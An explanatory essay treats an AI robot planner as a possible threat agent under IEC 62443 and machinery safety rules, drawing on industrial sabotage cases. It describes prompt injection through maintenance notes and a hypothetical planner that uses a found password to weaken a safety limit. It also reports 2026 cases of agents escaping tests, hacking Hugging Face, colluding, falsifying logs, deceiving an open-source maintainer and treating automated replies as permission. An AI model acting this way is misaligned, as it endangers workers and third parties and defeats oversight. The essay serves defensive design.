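# Treating an AI planner as a threat agent under IEC 62443 and machinery cybersecurity rules

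## The robot cell, its planner and the two kinds of protection

An AI planner is software that decides which tasks an industrial robot carries out and how it moves, and sends the commands to the robot's controller. Older robots repeat a path that a programmer taught them point by point. A planner uses a language model or another trained model to work out the path, and often the order of tasks, from camera images and written instructions. Anyone who installs such a robot must satisfy two sets of rules. IEC 62443, a series of international standards, covers the protection of industrial control systems against attackers. Machinery law and its supporting technical standards cover protection against injury, and the newer texts also require manufacturers to protect a machine's safety functions against tampering. The people who wrote these rules pictured attackers as humans, mostly outside the plant.

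Under both sets of rules, engineers begin with a risk assessment. On the security side, they list threat agents, which are persons or things whose actions could cause a breach, such as criminals, saboteurs and hostile states. (The term in Part 3-2 of IEC 62443 is "threat source".) Engineers would normally list a planner as equipment that needs protection. But it has valid credentials, a working connection to the robot and detailed knowledge of the cell, and a person with all three would count as an insider. What changes if engineers list the planner as a threat agent?

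### One cell

In an example cell, a robot arm lifts metal blanks off a pallet, loads them into a milling machine and stacks the finished parts. Several times a shift, a worker steps within the arm's reach to swap pallets or clear away chips.

The planner runs on an industrial computer in the control cabinet. It uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model is too large to run in the cabinet, so the computer sends camera images and a written prompt to a cloud service, which returns a plan. The prompt includes the day's work orders from the factory's production software and the maintenance notes that technicians type in after repairs.

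A robot controller accepts the planner's motion commands over a network cable, calculates how each joint must move and drives the motors. A separate safety controller has its own inputs: a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest person, sensors for the arm's speed, a door switch and the emergency-stop buttons. If the arm moves too fast or someone comes too close, the safety controller stops it, regardless of the planner's commands.

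The cell is imaginary, but its parts have counterparts in products and laboratories. *What makes NEXT different*, by the robot maker Yaskawa, describes connecting an industrial PC to the robot controller by Ethernet as a common way to add computing power. Yaskawa now also sells a controller with the AI computer inside the cabinet. According to Yaskawa's *What is the ACU*, that computer runs user-written applications, which can call the robot's motion services. This single small computer has one network port leading to the robot control module and another for the operator's handheld panel and general external communication.

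The link to a remote model has also been tested. *Vision-Language-Policy Model for Dynamic Robot Task Planning* (2025) describes experiments in which a robot's onboard computer sent a web request to a model on a second computer and usually received a task policy in under a second. That second computer was on site, whereas the model in the example cell runs in the cloud.

*VLM-DEWM* (2026), a design for manufacturing, shows what a planner's output looks like. One prompt instructs the model to break a command into sub-tasks such as "pick" and "place", each with its arguments and a list of the sub-tasks that must come first. A second instructs it to generate waypoints for the gripper (positions with orientations) that lead to the target and avoid a list of obstacles. A third, for work in contact with an object, instructs it to make small corrections to the gripper's pose using force-sensor data.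 The model can fail to follow the text instruction to avoid the listed obstacles, so something else in the cell has to protect people.

*VISOR* (2026) distinguishes vision-language models, which supply perception and high-level reasoning, from vision-language-action models, which turn images and words directly into low-level control signals. The planner in the example cell is a vision-language model. It chooses tasks, waypoints and speeds, and conventional software turns them into joint movements. *TrySee* (2026) divides the work similarly on a real robot in an industrial recycling environment. It uses separate modules to recognise objects and established motion-planning components to handle movement, because a general-purpose model is weak at recognising specialised objects and generating robot poses.

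None of this is standard factory practice yet. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint guide by nine government agencies from seven countries, typically places large language models in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. (Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes.) Closer to the machines, the guide mostly describes predictive models, such as those that spot a failing pump early. In the example cell, a language model sends commands to a motor controller, several layers below where such models are usually found.

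### What the planner may command

The integrator, the firm that assembled the cell, gave the planner an account on the robot controller. The table lists what the account is for and what the planner should be unable to change.

| Commands the planner may send | Safety settings it should not reach |
|---|---|
| Start, pause or cancel a task (load, unload, inspect) | The maximum speed that the safety controller monitors |
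| Target positions and waypoints for the gripper | The minimum distance to people and the scanner's protective fields |
| A working speed below the monitored limit | The stop functions, and the reset that follows a stop |
| Open or close the gripper | The choice between automatic and manual mode |
| Ask the milling machine to open its door or start a cycle | The safety controller's program, firmware and passwords |

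"Should not reach" is a design intention, but in many plants the safety controller has a network port for technicians to configure it, and that port may be on the same network as the industrial computer. The items in the left-hand column can also cause harm. For example, an arm carrying a sharp-edged part at a permitted speed along a permitted path can still cut someone.

### Functional safety and security

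The safety controller, with its sensors and switches, forms the cell's safety-related control system. IEC's technical specification *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 63074, 2023) defines this as the part of a machine's control system that implements a safety function, which is a function "whose failure can result in an immediate increase of the risk(s)". The monitored speed limit and the stop when someone comes too close are both safety functions. Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on such functions, and on other protective measures, working correctly. CISA and its partner agencies use "safety" only in this sense, which is narrower than the word's meaning in debates about AI.

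Safety engineers follow the IEC definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. For each safety function, they estimate how badly someone could be hurt and how likely that is, then derive how dependable the function must be. They express the result as a safety integrity level under IEC 62061 or a performance level under ISO 13849-1. They guard against failures, such as a worn relay or a broken wire, and against systematic faults, which a designer introduces by mistake and only a design change can remove. Neither kind of problem is timed to cause harm, so a relay is no more likely to stick because a worker is standing beside the arm.

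Security engineers defend against an opponent who makes choices. IEC 62443 defines an attack as an "assault on a system that derives from an intelligent threat", and IEC TS 63074 follows this definition. Security engineers usually say they protect confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and programs stay unaltered) and availability (the system stays usable).

Redundancy that protects well against random failures may do very little against a deliberate attack. Suppose that the safety controller has two channels, either of which can stop the arm, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing dangerously in a given period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in ten billion. But if one password opens the configuration of both channels, someone who has it can disable the second with hardly more effort than the first, so multiplying the two probabilities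 no longer gives the chance of losing both.

Product claims can mix up the two kinds of protection. Yaskawa writes that containers, which run applications in isolation from one another, ensure that a user application "cannot inadvertently crash the core robot motion safety systems". This may well be true of accidents, and it is an improvement on an earlier platform, where a crashed application could bring down the whole controller. The claim does not cover an application that sends well-formed commands with a harmful purpose.

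The disciplines grew up apart because they dealt with different equipment. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide from an alliance within the International Society of Automation (ISA), describes how control systems moved over two decades from each vendor's own technology to Windows and ordinary internet protocols, while their connections multiplied and attackers became more skilled. Before that shift, an outsider had few ways into a machine, so its builder could think mainly about faults. An attack on a control system can kill people, but computer security developed around offices and data, where, as ISAGCA notes, a successful attack mainly causes loss of money and privacy.

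The committee behind the ISA standards first looked at existing computer-security practice and found it insufficient for plants. Locking an account after several wrong passwords makes sense in an office, but doing so on an operator's panel during an emergency could injure someone. Part 3-3 of IEC 62443 therefore prohibits security measures from impairing "essential functions", including safety functions and the operator's ability to see and handle the equipment, unless a risk assessment supports it. Separate committees still prepare the standards. IEC technical committee 65, for industrial process measurement and control, prepared part 3-3, and technical committee 44, for the electrical side of machinery safety, prepared IEC TS 63074.

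### IEC 62443 and the people it addresses

ISA and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly develop IEC 62443, which covers the "industrial automation and control system". According to ISAGCA, this term includes not only hardware and software but also the personnel and policies that can affect the safe, secure and reliable operation of the process. By that definition, the planner is part of the system from the day it is installed, and so are the technicians whose notes it reads.

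The series assigns duties by role. The asset owner, here the factory, runs the plant and is responsible for its security. Integration service providers design, install and commission the automation, and maintenance service providers support it afterwards. Product suppliers make the components, which here include the arm, the two controllers and the planner software. The company that runs the cloud model is harder to classify. It resembles a product supplier, but its product never enters the factory, and it may be able to replace the model without anyone touching the cell.

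Three parts of the series carry most of the weight for a robot cell:

- Part 3-2 (2020) governs risk assessment. The asset owner and the integrator divide the installation into zones, groups of assets with common security requirements, and conduits, the communication paths between them. For each they set a target on a four-step scale of security levels, which rises with the strength of the attacker. ISAGCA points out that part 3-2 lays down requirements for the assessment but leaves the exact method to the asset owner.
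- Part 3-3 (2013) lists technical requirements for a whole control system and assigns them to the security levels.
- Part 4-2 (2019) does the same for single components: embedded devices such as the robot controller, general-purpose computers, network equipment and software applications.

All three parts appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. IEC sells the full texts, but the free preview of part 3-3, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), lists the titles of its 51 system requirements without their wording. Some of the titles sound relevant to a planner, such as "Software process and device identification and authentication", "Input validation" and "Deterministic output".

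The requirements fall under seven headings, which an IEC overview of the series calls foundational requirements. A draft amendment from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, would align part 4-2 with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The draft, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), has a sentence on each heading. The middle column condenses those sentences, and the right-hand column applies them to the example cell.

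| Foundational requirement | What it demands | In the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication control | Establish reliably who or what is seeking access | The robot controller verifies that a command comes from the planner's account |
| 2. Use control | Enforce the privileges of authenticated users and monitor their use | The planner's account can start a task but cannot change a speed limit |
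| 3. System integrity | Prevent unauthorised manipulation or modification | Nobody can alter the planner's software without permission |
| 4. Data confidentiality | Prevent unauthorised disclosure of stored or transmitted information | Camera images stay private on their way to the cloud |
| 5. Restricted data flow | Segment networks and limit unnecessary traffic | The industrial computer can contact the cloud model and no other outside address |
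| 6. Timely response to events | Report violations with evidence and correct them promptly | A refused command raises an alert that a person sees |
| 7. Resource availability | Protect essential functions against degradation or denial | A flood of planner requests cannot delay a stop |

The draft counts software processes and devices as "users" alongside humans, so a planner can have an identity, an account and privileges under IEC 62443 without any change to the vocabulary. Being a user does not make it a threat actor, however. ISAGCA's list of threat actors covers insiders ("accidental or intentional"), hacktivists, cybercriminals, organised crime and state-sponsored attackers. Software could perhaps count as an insider, but every other entry is a kind of person or organisation.

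### Three ways a planner can cause harm

A planner can make mistakes. For example, it may mistake a half-open machine door for an open one, causing the arm to strike the door. Such mistakes are to be expected with current models. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025), which tested learned robot models on industrial picking and placing, reports limits in precision, real-time response and stability. CISA adds model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when a plant's processes or data diverge from the model's training data. Developers also usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same scene may produce a good plan one time and a bad one another.

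Alternatively, someone else may subvert the planner. An attacker who can write to the maintenance log could add a line saying that the scanner is faulty and that the arm should keep working at full speed while a person is nearby. This attack is called prompt injection if the model treats the line as an instruction, even though it comes from someone with no authority to give one. Images in a model's input can be used in the same way. The attacker might instead tamper with the model or the software around it. CISA names both routes and warns that manipulation of AI data, models and software can bypass functional safety measures. In either case, the threat agent is the human attacker, who acts through the planner.

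The planner may also pursue an end that its operators did not authorise. Suppose they ask for 400 parts by the end of the shift, and protective stops keep slowing the work. The planner finds the safety controller's password in a maintenance note, logs in, shortens the minimum distance to people and meets the target. It has read the scene correctly, and nobody has tampered with it. The worker by the pallet is in the same danger whether or not the planner wants anything in the human sense, so "pursue" here means only that it selects actions that lead towards an outcome, including actions outside its permission.

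Any of these causes could produce the same dangerous swing of the arm, but the remedies differ. Engineers can guard against error by improving the planner's perception and by designing safety functions on the assumption that wrong commands will arrive. They can guard against subversion by authenticating the sources of text and restricting who may write to the log. These measures do little about an unauthorised end, because the planner perceives the cell correctly and no outsider is involved. The remedy in that case is to limit what the planner itself can reach and do.

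It can be hard to tell an error from the pursuit of an unauthorised goal. If the operators in the example had told the planner to "remove the causes of delay", the changed safety setting might look like a misreading of a careless order. The planner's behaviour after it is refused access can help distinguish the two. A planner that has misjudged what it may access will usually fail at the same point again, whereas one pursuing an unauthorised goal may try another account or network path. This sign is imperfect because planners also retry and replan after ordinary failures, as their developers intend.

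If the risk assessment treats the planner only as equipment, engineers work out how to protect it from others. Once it is treated as a threat agent, they must also work out how to protect the cell from the planner, including which credentials it could use or find, how skilled it is, and which safety settings would withstand it. The safety controller stops the arm regardless of why it is moving too fast, so a safety engineer may object that this analysis adds nothing. That objection holds as long as the planner cannot change the safety controller's settings. It is far from clear that the standards or machinery law require anyone to ensure that a component of the cell cannot do so.

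## Industrial incidents in which the attacker held a trusted position

In the best-documented cases of attackers bypassing an industrial plant's protections, they acted from a position that the control system trusted. None of the five incidents below involved a robot or an AI model, but they are relevant to the example cell because its planner starts with much of the access and knowledge that these attackers had or worked to obtain.

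### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Maroochy Shire, a district of about 120,000 people north of Brisbane in Australia, ran its 142 sewage pumping stations by radio. At each station a small computer, the PDS Compact 500, started and stopped the pumps on instruction from a control centre and sent alarms back. Vitek Boden was the site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed the system. He resigned in December 1999 after about two years. He asked the council for a job, and it turned him down in January.

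Abrams and Weiss reconstruct what Boden did next in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, using court records and the utility's own presentation. Boden had a PDS Compact 500 that belonged to his former employer. He connected it to a two-way radio tuned to the network's repeater stations and to a laptop containing the program that Hunter Watertech's engineers used to change station settings. He drove around the district with this equipment and sent commands to the pumping stations on at least 46 occasions between 28 February and 23 April 2000.

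Boden had never worked for the council. He apparently needed no password, because the network had no security defences and a computer with the right software and radio frequency could impersonate a pumping station by sending that station's number. His commands were valid in form because they came from the same model of computer and the same program as legitimate ones. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. The safeguards in the published accounts were those alarms, which Boden could switch off, and technicians who could drive out and work the pumps by hand.

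For weeks the people in charge took the faults for the normal problems of a new system. Robert Stringfellow, the engineer responsible for the water and sewage systems, later said it was easier at first to blame installation errors. Engineers reinstalled the software, but pump settings kept changing in ways the system could not have caused by itself. There were no logs to consult. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), Hunter Watertech installed a program to record the radio traffic only in early February, after the trouble had started.

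A Hunter Watertech employee named Yager noticed that the corrupting messages carried the address of pumping station 14. He visited the station and found nothing wrong, so he renumbered it as station 3. From then on, any message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March he exchanged messages with the false station and temporarily blocked it. The intruder switched to the number 1, and Yager's own computer briefly lost access to the network.

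A station overflowed ten days later, by Idaho National Laboratory's dating. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran through more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal. The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. The number of faults did not return to normal until October.

Police stopped Boden's car on the evening of 23 April, within about an hour of an intrusion that disabled alarms at four stations. Accounts of the arrest differ. Abrams and Weiss first describe a chance traffic stop, but in their more detailed narrative Boden was already under surveillance, and Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* credits private investigators hired by the utility. A court sentenced him to two years in prison. Queensland Judgments, a database of the state's court decisions,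 lists 30 counts, six of which the appeal court set aside in May 2002.

At trial, Boden argued that malfunctions or mistakes by council employees could have produced some of the messages. He pointed to three identical ones, sent on the same day from addresses 000, 099 and 004. A former project engineer testified that the same configuration program had generated all three. The engineer and Yager attributed only the message from 004 to the intruder, and the other two to staff who were trying to repair the damage. Investigators could not tell the saboteur's messages from the staff's by content alone, so they needed the addresses, Yager's log and the times at which Boden's laptop had started up and shut down. This would be harder with a planner's account, because the planner's mistakes and any deliberate misuse would carry the same address.

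### The Ukrainian power cuts, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's response team for industrial control systems, places the three attacks within 30 minutes of one another. The investigators interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not independently review the technical evidence, so the alert relies heavily on those interviews.

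*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, describes how outsiders gained trusted access to three power companies. Employees received emails with Word and Excel attachments and enabled the macros, which installed the BlackEnergy 3 malware. The attackers collected passwords and used them to enter the control network through the companies' own remote-access connections, which do not appear to have required a second proof of identity. They seem to have been inside for more than six months before the blackout. Each company used a different control system, and the attackers learned to operate all three.

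By December 2015, the attackers could operate the Ukrainian power grid as a dispatcher could. They took control of the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened breakers through the ordinary control screens. "Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid", by SANS and E-ISAC, puts the number of substations disconnected at 27 or more. That is probably too low, as the report also suggests, because its own summary lists 30 at one company alone.

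The attackers caused the outage by operating the control system directly, without exploiting any flaw in its software. Their malware helped them get in and slow down repairs. While the breakers were opening, they also replaced the firmware in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so that even a recovered workstation could not close the breakers again. They wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and tied up at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls.

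A breaker is a protective device that opens to cut off a faulty line. An order to open one is a routine command on a power grid, and no safety function blocked it. The outage made the attack obvious. Staff switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours, but all three companies were still running under constraints when the US alert appeared two months later.

ICS-CERT advised plant owners to draw up plans for safe operation or shutdown that assume the control system "is actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The advice holds regardless of who or what has turned the system against its operators, so a factory could apply it unchanged to an AI planner. SANS and E-ISAC add two measures that would have limited the intruders even after they had valid accounts. The control software can require an operator to confirm a command, and it can give each workstation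 or user an "area of responsibility", so that an intruder who takes over one workstation can open breakers in only one part of the network. Allowing only approved programs to run would have done little at that stage, because the attackers used approved remote-administration features.

### Stuxnet, discovered in 2010

Stuxnet was malware written to damage the gas centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a control-system security specialist's analysis of the code, identifies two attacks, although most accounts describe only one. The earlier and more elaborate attack targeted the plant's protection system.

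Iran's centrifuges broke often, and the protection system kept the plant running when they did. If a centrifuge vibrated, valves isolated it from the rest. If pressure then built up in the surrounding group, an exhaust valve released the gas. Stuxnet took over the Siemens controllers that ran these valves and placed itself between their normal program and the electrical signals going in and out. Under certain process conditions, it recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds and replayed them in a loop. The normal program kept running, but it received the recording as input and its outputs had no effect. Operators' screens and software alarms indicated normal operation while Stuxnet closed valves and let the pressure rise. Separate pressure controllers could still have opened the exhaust valves. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of these controllers'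 sensors so that any pressure would read as normal.

The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. Stuxnet raised it from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 in a fifteen-minute sequence. About a month later, it slowed the rotors to 120 and brought them back up, which took fifty minutes. During the attack, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program, which therefore stopped updating the speed values in the controller's memory. Any display that read those values would have kept showing the old, normal figures. Popular accounts often wrongly attribute the replayed readings to this attack. Stuxnet did not interfere with the protection system this time, and that system would have isolated the centrifuges that broke.

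Stuxnet entered Natanz through contractors with legitimate access, who unknowingly carried infected laptops and USB sticks into the plant and connected them to its most critical systems. Langner considers such unwitting helpers a much bigger problem than the few insiders who might develop malicious intentions. Stuxnet's commands were also valid in form. On the office-type computers it used previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates, but on the controllers it used product features rather than programming errors, and a supplier cannot remove those features with a quick patch.

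The malware went undetected for years. Someone submitted a sample of the early version to an online virus-checking service in 2007, but no antivirus company recognised what it was. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus firm, found the later version in 2010, after the attackers had enabled it to spread by itself. Langner thinks workers at the plant could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

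The damage Stuxnet caused is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakages would explain. They called their assessment preliminary and suggested Stuxnet as a possible cause. Langner also accepts that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause, since no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. He estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back by two years.

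Of the attackers in these five incidents, Stuxnet is in one respect the most like a planner, because no human sent its individual commands. It monitored the process and started the pressure attack when conditions matched. In August 2010, Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers that Stuxnet's makers had used to follow and modify the campaign, and from then on it ran entirely on its own. But Stuxnet could not adapt. The pressure attack fitted one arrangement of centrifuges, and a change in their number or grouping would have made the attack useless or crashed it. A planner is installed because it works out a new sequence whenever the scene changes.

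### Triton, 2017

Langner also warned in 2013 that safety controllers, despite their redundancy and code checks, had not been built to withstand a cyberattack. In 2017, attackers loaded malware onto the Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were designed to shut the process down if it left its safe range. They were separate from the equipment that ran production, much as the safety controller in the example cell is separate from the robot controller.

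FireEye, the security company that investigated the attack, described it in December 2017. The attackers had gained remote access to an engineering workstation, a computer that engineers use to program the safety controllers. From there they ran malware, now known as Triton, that communicated with the controllers in the manufacturer's own protocol and could read and rewrite their programs. The controllers could not distinguish these messages from an engineer's. Each controller has a key switch that determines whether it accepts a new program, but staff had left the key in the position that allows programming.

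The safety controllers exposed the attack by stopping the plant, but they did not identify it as an attack. A Triconex controller runs its program on three processors and compares them. Some of the attackers' code failed a validation check between the processors, so the controllers went into their safe state. This caused two emergency shutdowns, according to US prosecutors, who made charges against an employee of a Russian research institute public in 2022. There were no known injuries. FireEye judged that the attackers had not meant to cause a shutdown and had probably been working towards physical damage. The comparison exposed the attack because the attackers made a mistake, and it would not have detected an altered program that all three processors accepted.

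This incident bears most directly on the safety engineer's objection that a planner's intentions do not matter as long as the safety controller stops the arm. The Saudi plant also had an independent safety controller, but anyone who controlled the workstation used to reprogram it could change its limits. A planner that can reach the safety controller's configuration port and has found the password may need only one more piece of software to do the same. A key switch would prevent this, provided that someone turns it back and removes the key after each service visit.

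### Oldsmar, 2021

In February 2021, the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that an intruder had tried to poison the water supply of Oldsmar, a city of about 15,000 people. He said that on 5 February an operator at the treatment plant saw his cursor move by itself and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Plants add small amounts of this caustic chemical to control acidity. The operator immediately put the setting back. US agencies wrote soon afterwards that the intruder had probably come in through TeamViewer, a remote-access program that plant staff also used.

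Two years later, Oldsmar's former city manager said publicly that there had been no attack and that an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. Neither statement proves that the change was an error, but Oldsmar can no longer be cited reliably as a case of sabotage.

In either version, the control system received a valid command through an authorised channel and carried it out. No one was hurt and no contaminated water reached customers. The operator's attention was the first safeguard. Officials said there were others, since the water would have taken more than a day to reach any household and sensors would have measured its acidity on the way. A fixed upper limit on the setting, in a device that operators could not change from their screen, would have rejected 11,100 parts per million whether it came from an intruder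 or a careless employee. This protection suits a planner well because it works regardless of why the planner sent the command.

### Comparing the attackers with the planner

The table sets each attacker beside the planner of the example cell. For Oldsmar it takes the original account, with an intruder.

| Incident | What the planner has too | What the planner lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire | Detailed knowledge of the equipment and a controller that accepts its commands | Stolen hardware, a car, and hours out of the owner's sight |
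| Ukraine | A valid account whose everyday functions can do harm | Control over many sites, and the means to lock operators out |
| Stuxnet | The ability to act on process data without a human sending each command | A foothold inside the controller, and a private test plant |
| Triton | Possibly a network path to the safety controller | The engineering workstation and its programming tools |
| Oldsmar | Authority to change working values | Anonymity, since its commands arrive under its own account |

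The planner's biggest advantage over most of these attackers is that it already has access. The groups behind the Ukrainian blackout and Triton had to break in, and Stuxnet's makers needed contractors to carry their code. Breaking in takes time and leaves traces. Defenders in Ukraine had more than six months to notice an odd login, and much of the advice that followed deals with that period, such as training staff to distrust attachments, requiring two-factor authentication and watching for new connections out of the plant. None of that advice applies to a planner, which receives its account on the day the integrator commissions the cell. The advice that still applies concerns what a legitimate user may do, such as the area of responsibility and the confirmation step.

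Boden is the nearest human equivalent. He had helped to install the system, and witnesses at his trial said that the intruder knew it better than the council's technical staff were likely to. By the time of the attack, however, he had lost his official position and needed stolen equipment to get back in. A planner in service is closer to Boden in 1999, when he was still the site supervisor, but it works from different information. A language model has general information about industrial products and protocols from its training, as well as whatever its prompt contains, but it may have none about the wiring of a particular cabinet unless somebody has written it down.

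Langner concludes that Stuxnet's makers must have tested the code on a working replica of the centrifuges, filled with real uranium gas, because empty machines would have behaved differently. A planner has no replica, so if it probed the cell's limits, it would have to do so on the production equipment, where refused commands and unexplained stops can end up in a log. But it observes the real process on every shift, and it can learn something about where the scanner's fields begin when the cell stops for an approaching worker.

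Boden's actions went unrecorded at first because the system kept no logs. With an AI planner, an engineer can in principle record every prompt it receives and every plan and command it produces, which is much closer supervision than any employee would tolerate. But the record has to come from a device that the planner cannot alter. If the operator's screen in the example cell takes its status messages from the planner's computer, the operator sees what the planner reports, and the false readings at Natanz show the danger of relying on those reports. The safety controller avoids this problem as long as its scanner and speed sensors are wired to it directly.

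Personnel measures have no obvious counterpart for an AI planner. Abrams and Weiss list screening, termination procedures and sanctions among the controls that the council should have required of its contractor. These work partly because people have careers and liberty to lose, and there is no reason to think that the prospect of dismissal or prison restrains a planner in the same way. Boden's resignation after a quarrel might also have warned both organisations, but a planner does not resign. Unlike employers, engineers can run the same planner through thousands of trial situations before they give it an account, although they would have to start again with a new version of the cloud model.

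A planner cannot by itself turn a key, pick up a radio or plug in a cable, so a key switch that a person operates protects better against a planner than against Boden. But the planner in this cell has an arm, which none of the remote attackers had. An integrator who treats the planner as a threat agent would have to check whether the layout lets the arm reach a switch, a connector or the scanner's window.

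The five incidents are least comparable to a robot cell in how quickly harm occurs. In all five, it built up over minutes, hours or months, and people often had a chance to step in. The Oldsmar operator, by the original account, put the setting back as soon as he saw it change, and Ukrainian crews restored power the same day. A robot arm can injure the worker beside the pallet in a fraction of a second, too fast for an operator watching a screen to reverse the movement. The robot cell's limits therefore have to be in force before the command arrives, and the planner must be unable to change them.

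## AI agents that went beyond their authorised scope in 2026

An integrator has little reason to defend a cell against its own planner unless a model might attack something without a human directing it to. In the summer of 2026, AI agents did this several times during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools and choosing each step itself. The planner in the example cell is also an agent, and its tools include a robot arm.

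### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models got past the controls separating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

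Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had mistakenly received tasks that were impossible because the specified weakness could not be exploited. Agents looking for a way to cheat on these tasks noticed one another through an internal service they were all allowed to use. About 1,200 of them turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

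No outsider directed the agents. Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. In METR's reading, however, they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the required data, but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. They broke into another company's systems to get round that check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented.

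OpenAI and Hugging Face both say the agents were pursuing their task and had no malicious intent. Lack of malicious intent does not exclude them from ISAGCA's list of threat actors, which includes accidental insiders. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly took part. The participants were a small minority of all the agents launched, although some of the others may never have found the board.

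Some agents also falsified the record of their actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These were all small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than a human. METR could not rule out having missed larger falsifications. This is another reason to keep a planner's log on a device that the planner cannot alter.

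METR's investigation was limited because OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential material, and because the investigators could not query the main model. There was also so much data that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

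### The AI Security Institute's tests

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident, during tests in which it gave agents the task of breaking into simulated company networks. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking). AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

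Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Both responses suggest that it had not simply misjudged its permissions.

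AISI identifies several causes. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also went out of bounds when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet for attacks, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. A planner's prompt could easily have a similar gap if an integrator tells the planner to keep the arm out of a protective field but does not think to forbid it from changing the field.

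The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI could not determine when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, which makes it harder to say how deliberate the behaviour was. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but warns that harm may arise when capable agents with privileged access act beyond their authorised scope. The planner has such access through its account on the robot controller.

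In September, AISI reported on a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, in a simulation that put no live systems at risk. The test measured how often the model would attack software outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The classifiers were again off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra proposed the attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, so its rate might be lower on a fresh task.

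AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After the Ukrainian blackout, SANS and E-ISAC recommended a confirmation step, but a planner's request for confirmation protects the cell only if a person reads it and can refuse.

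The main weakness of the September result is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently because of it. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

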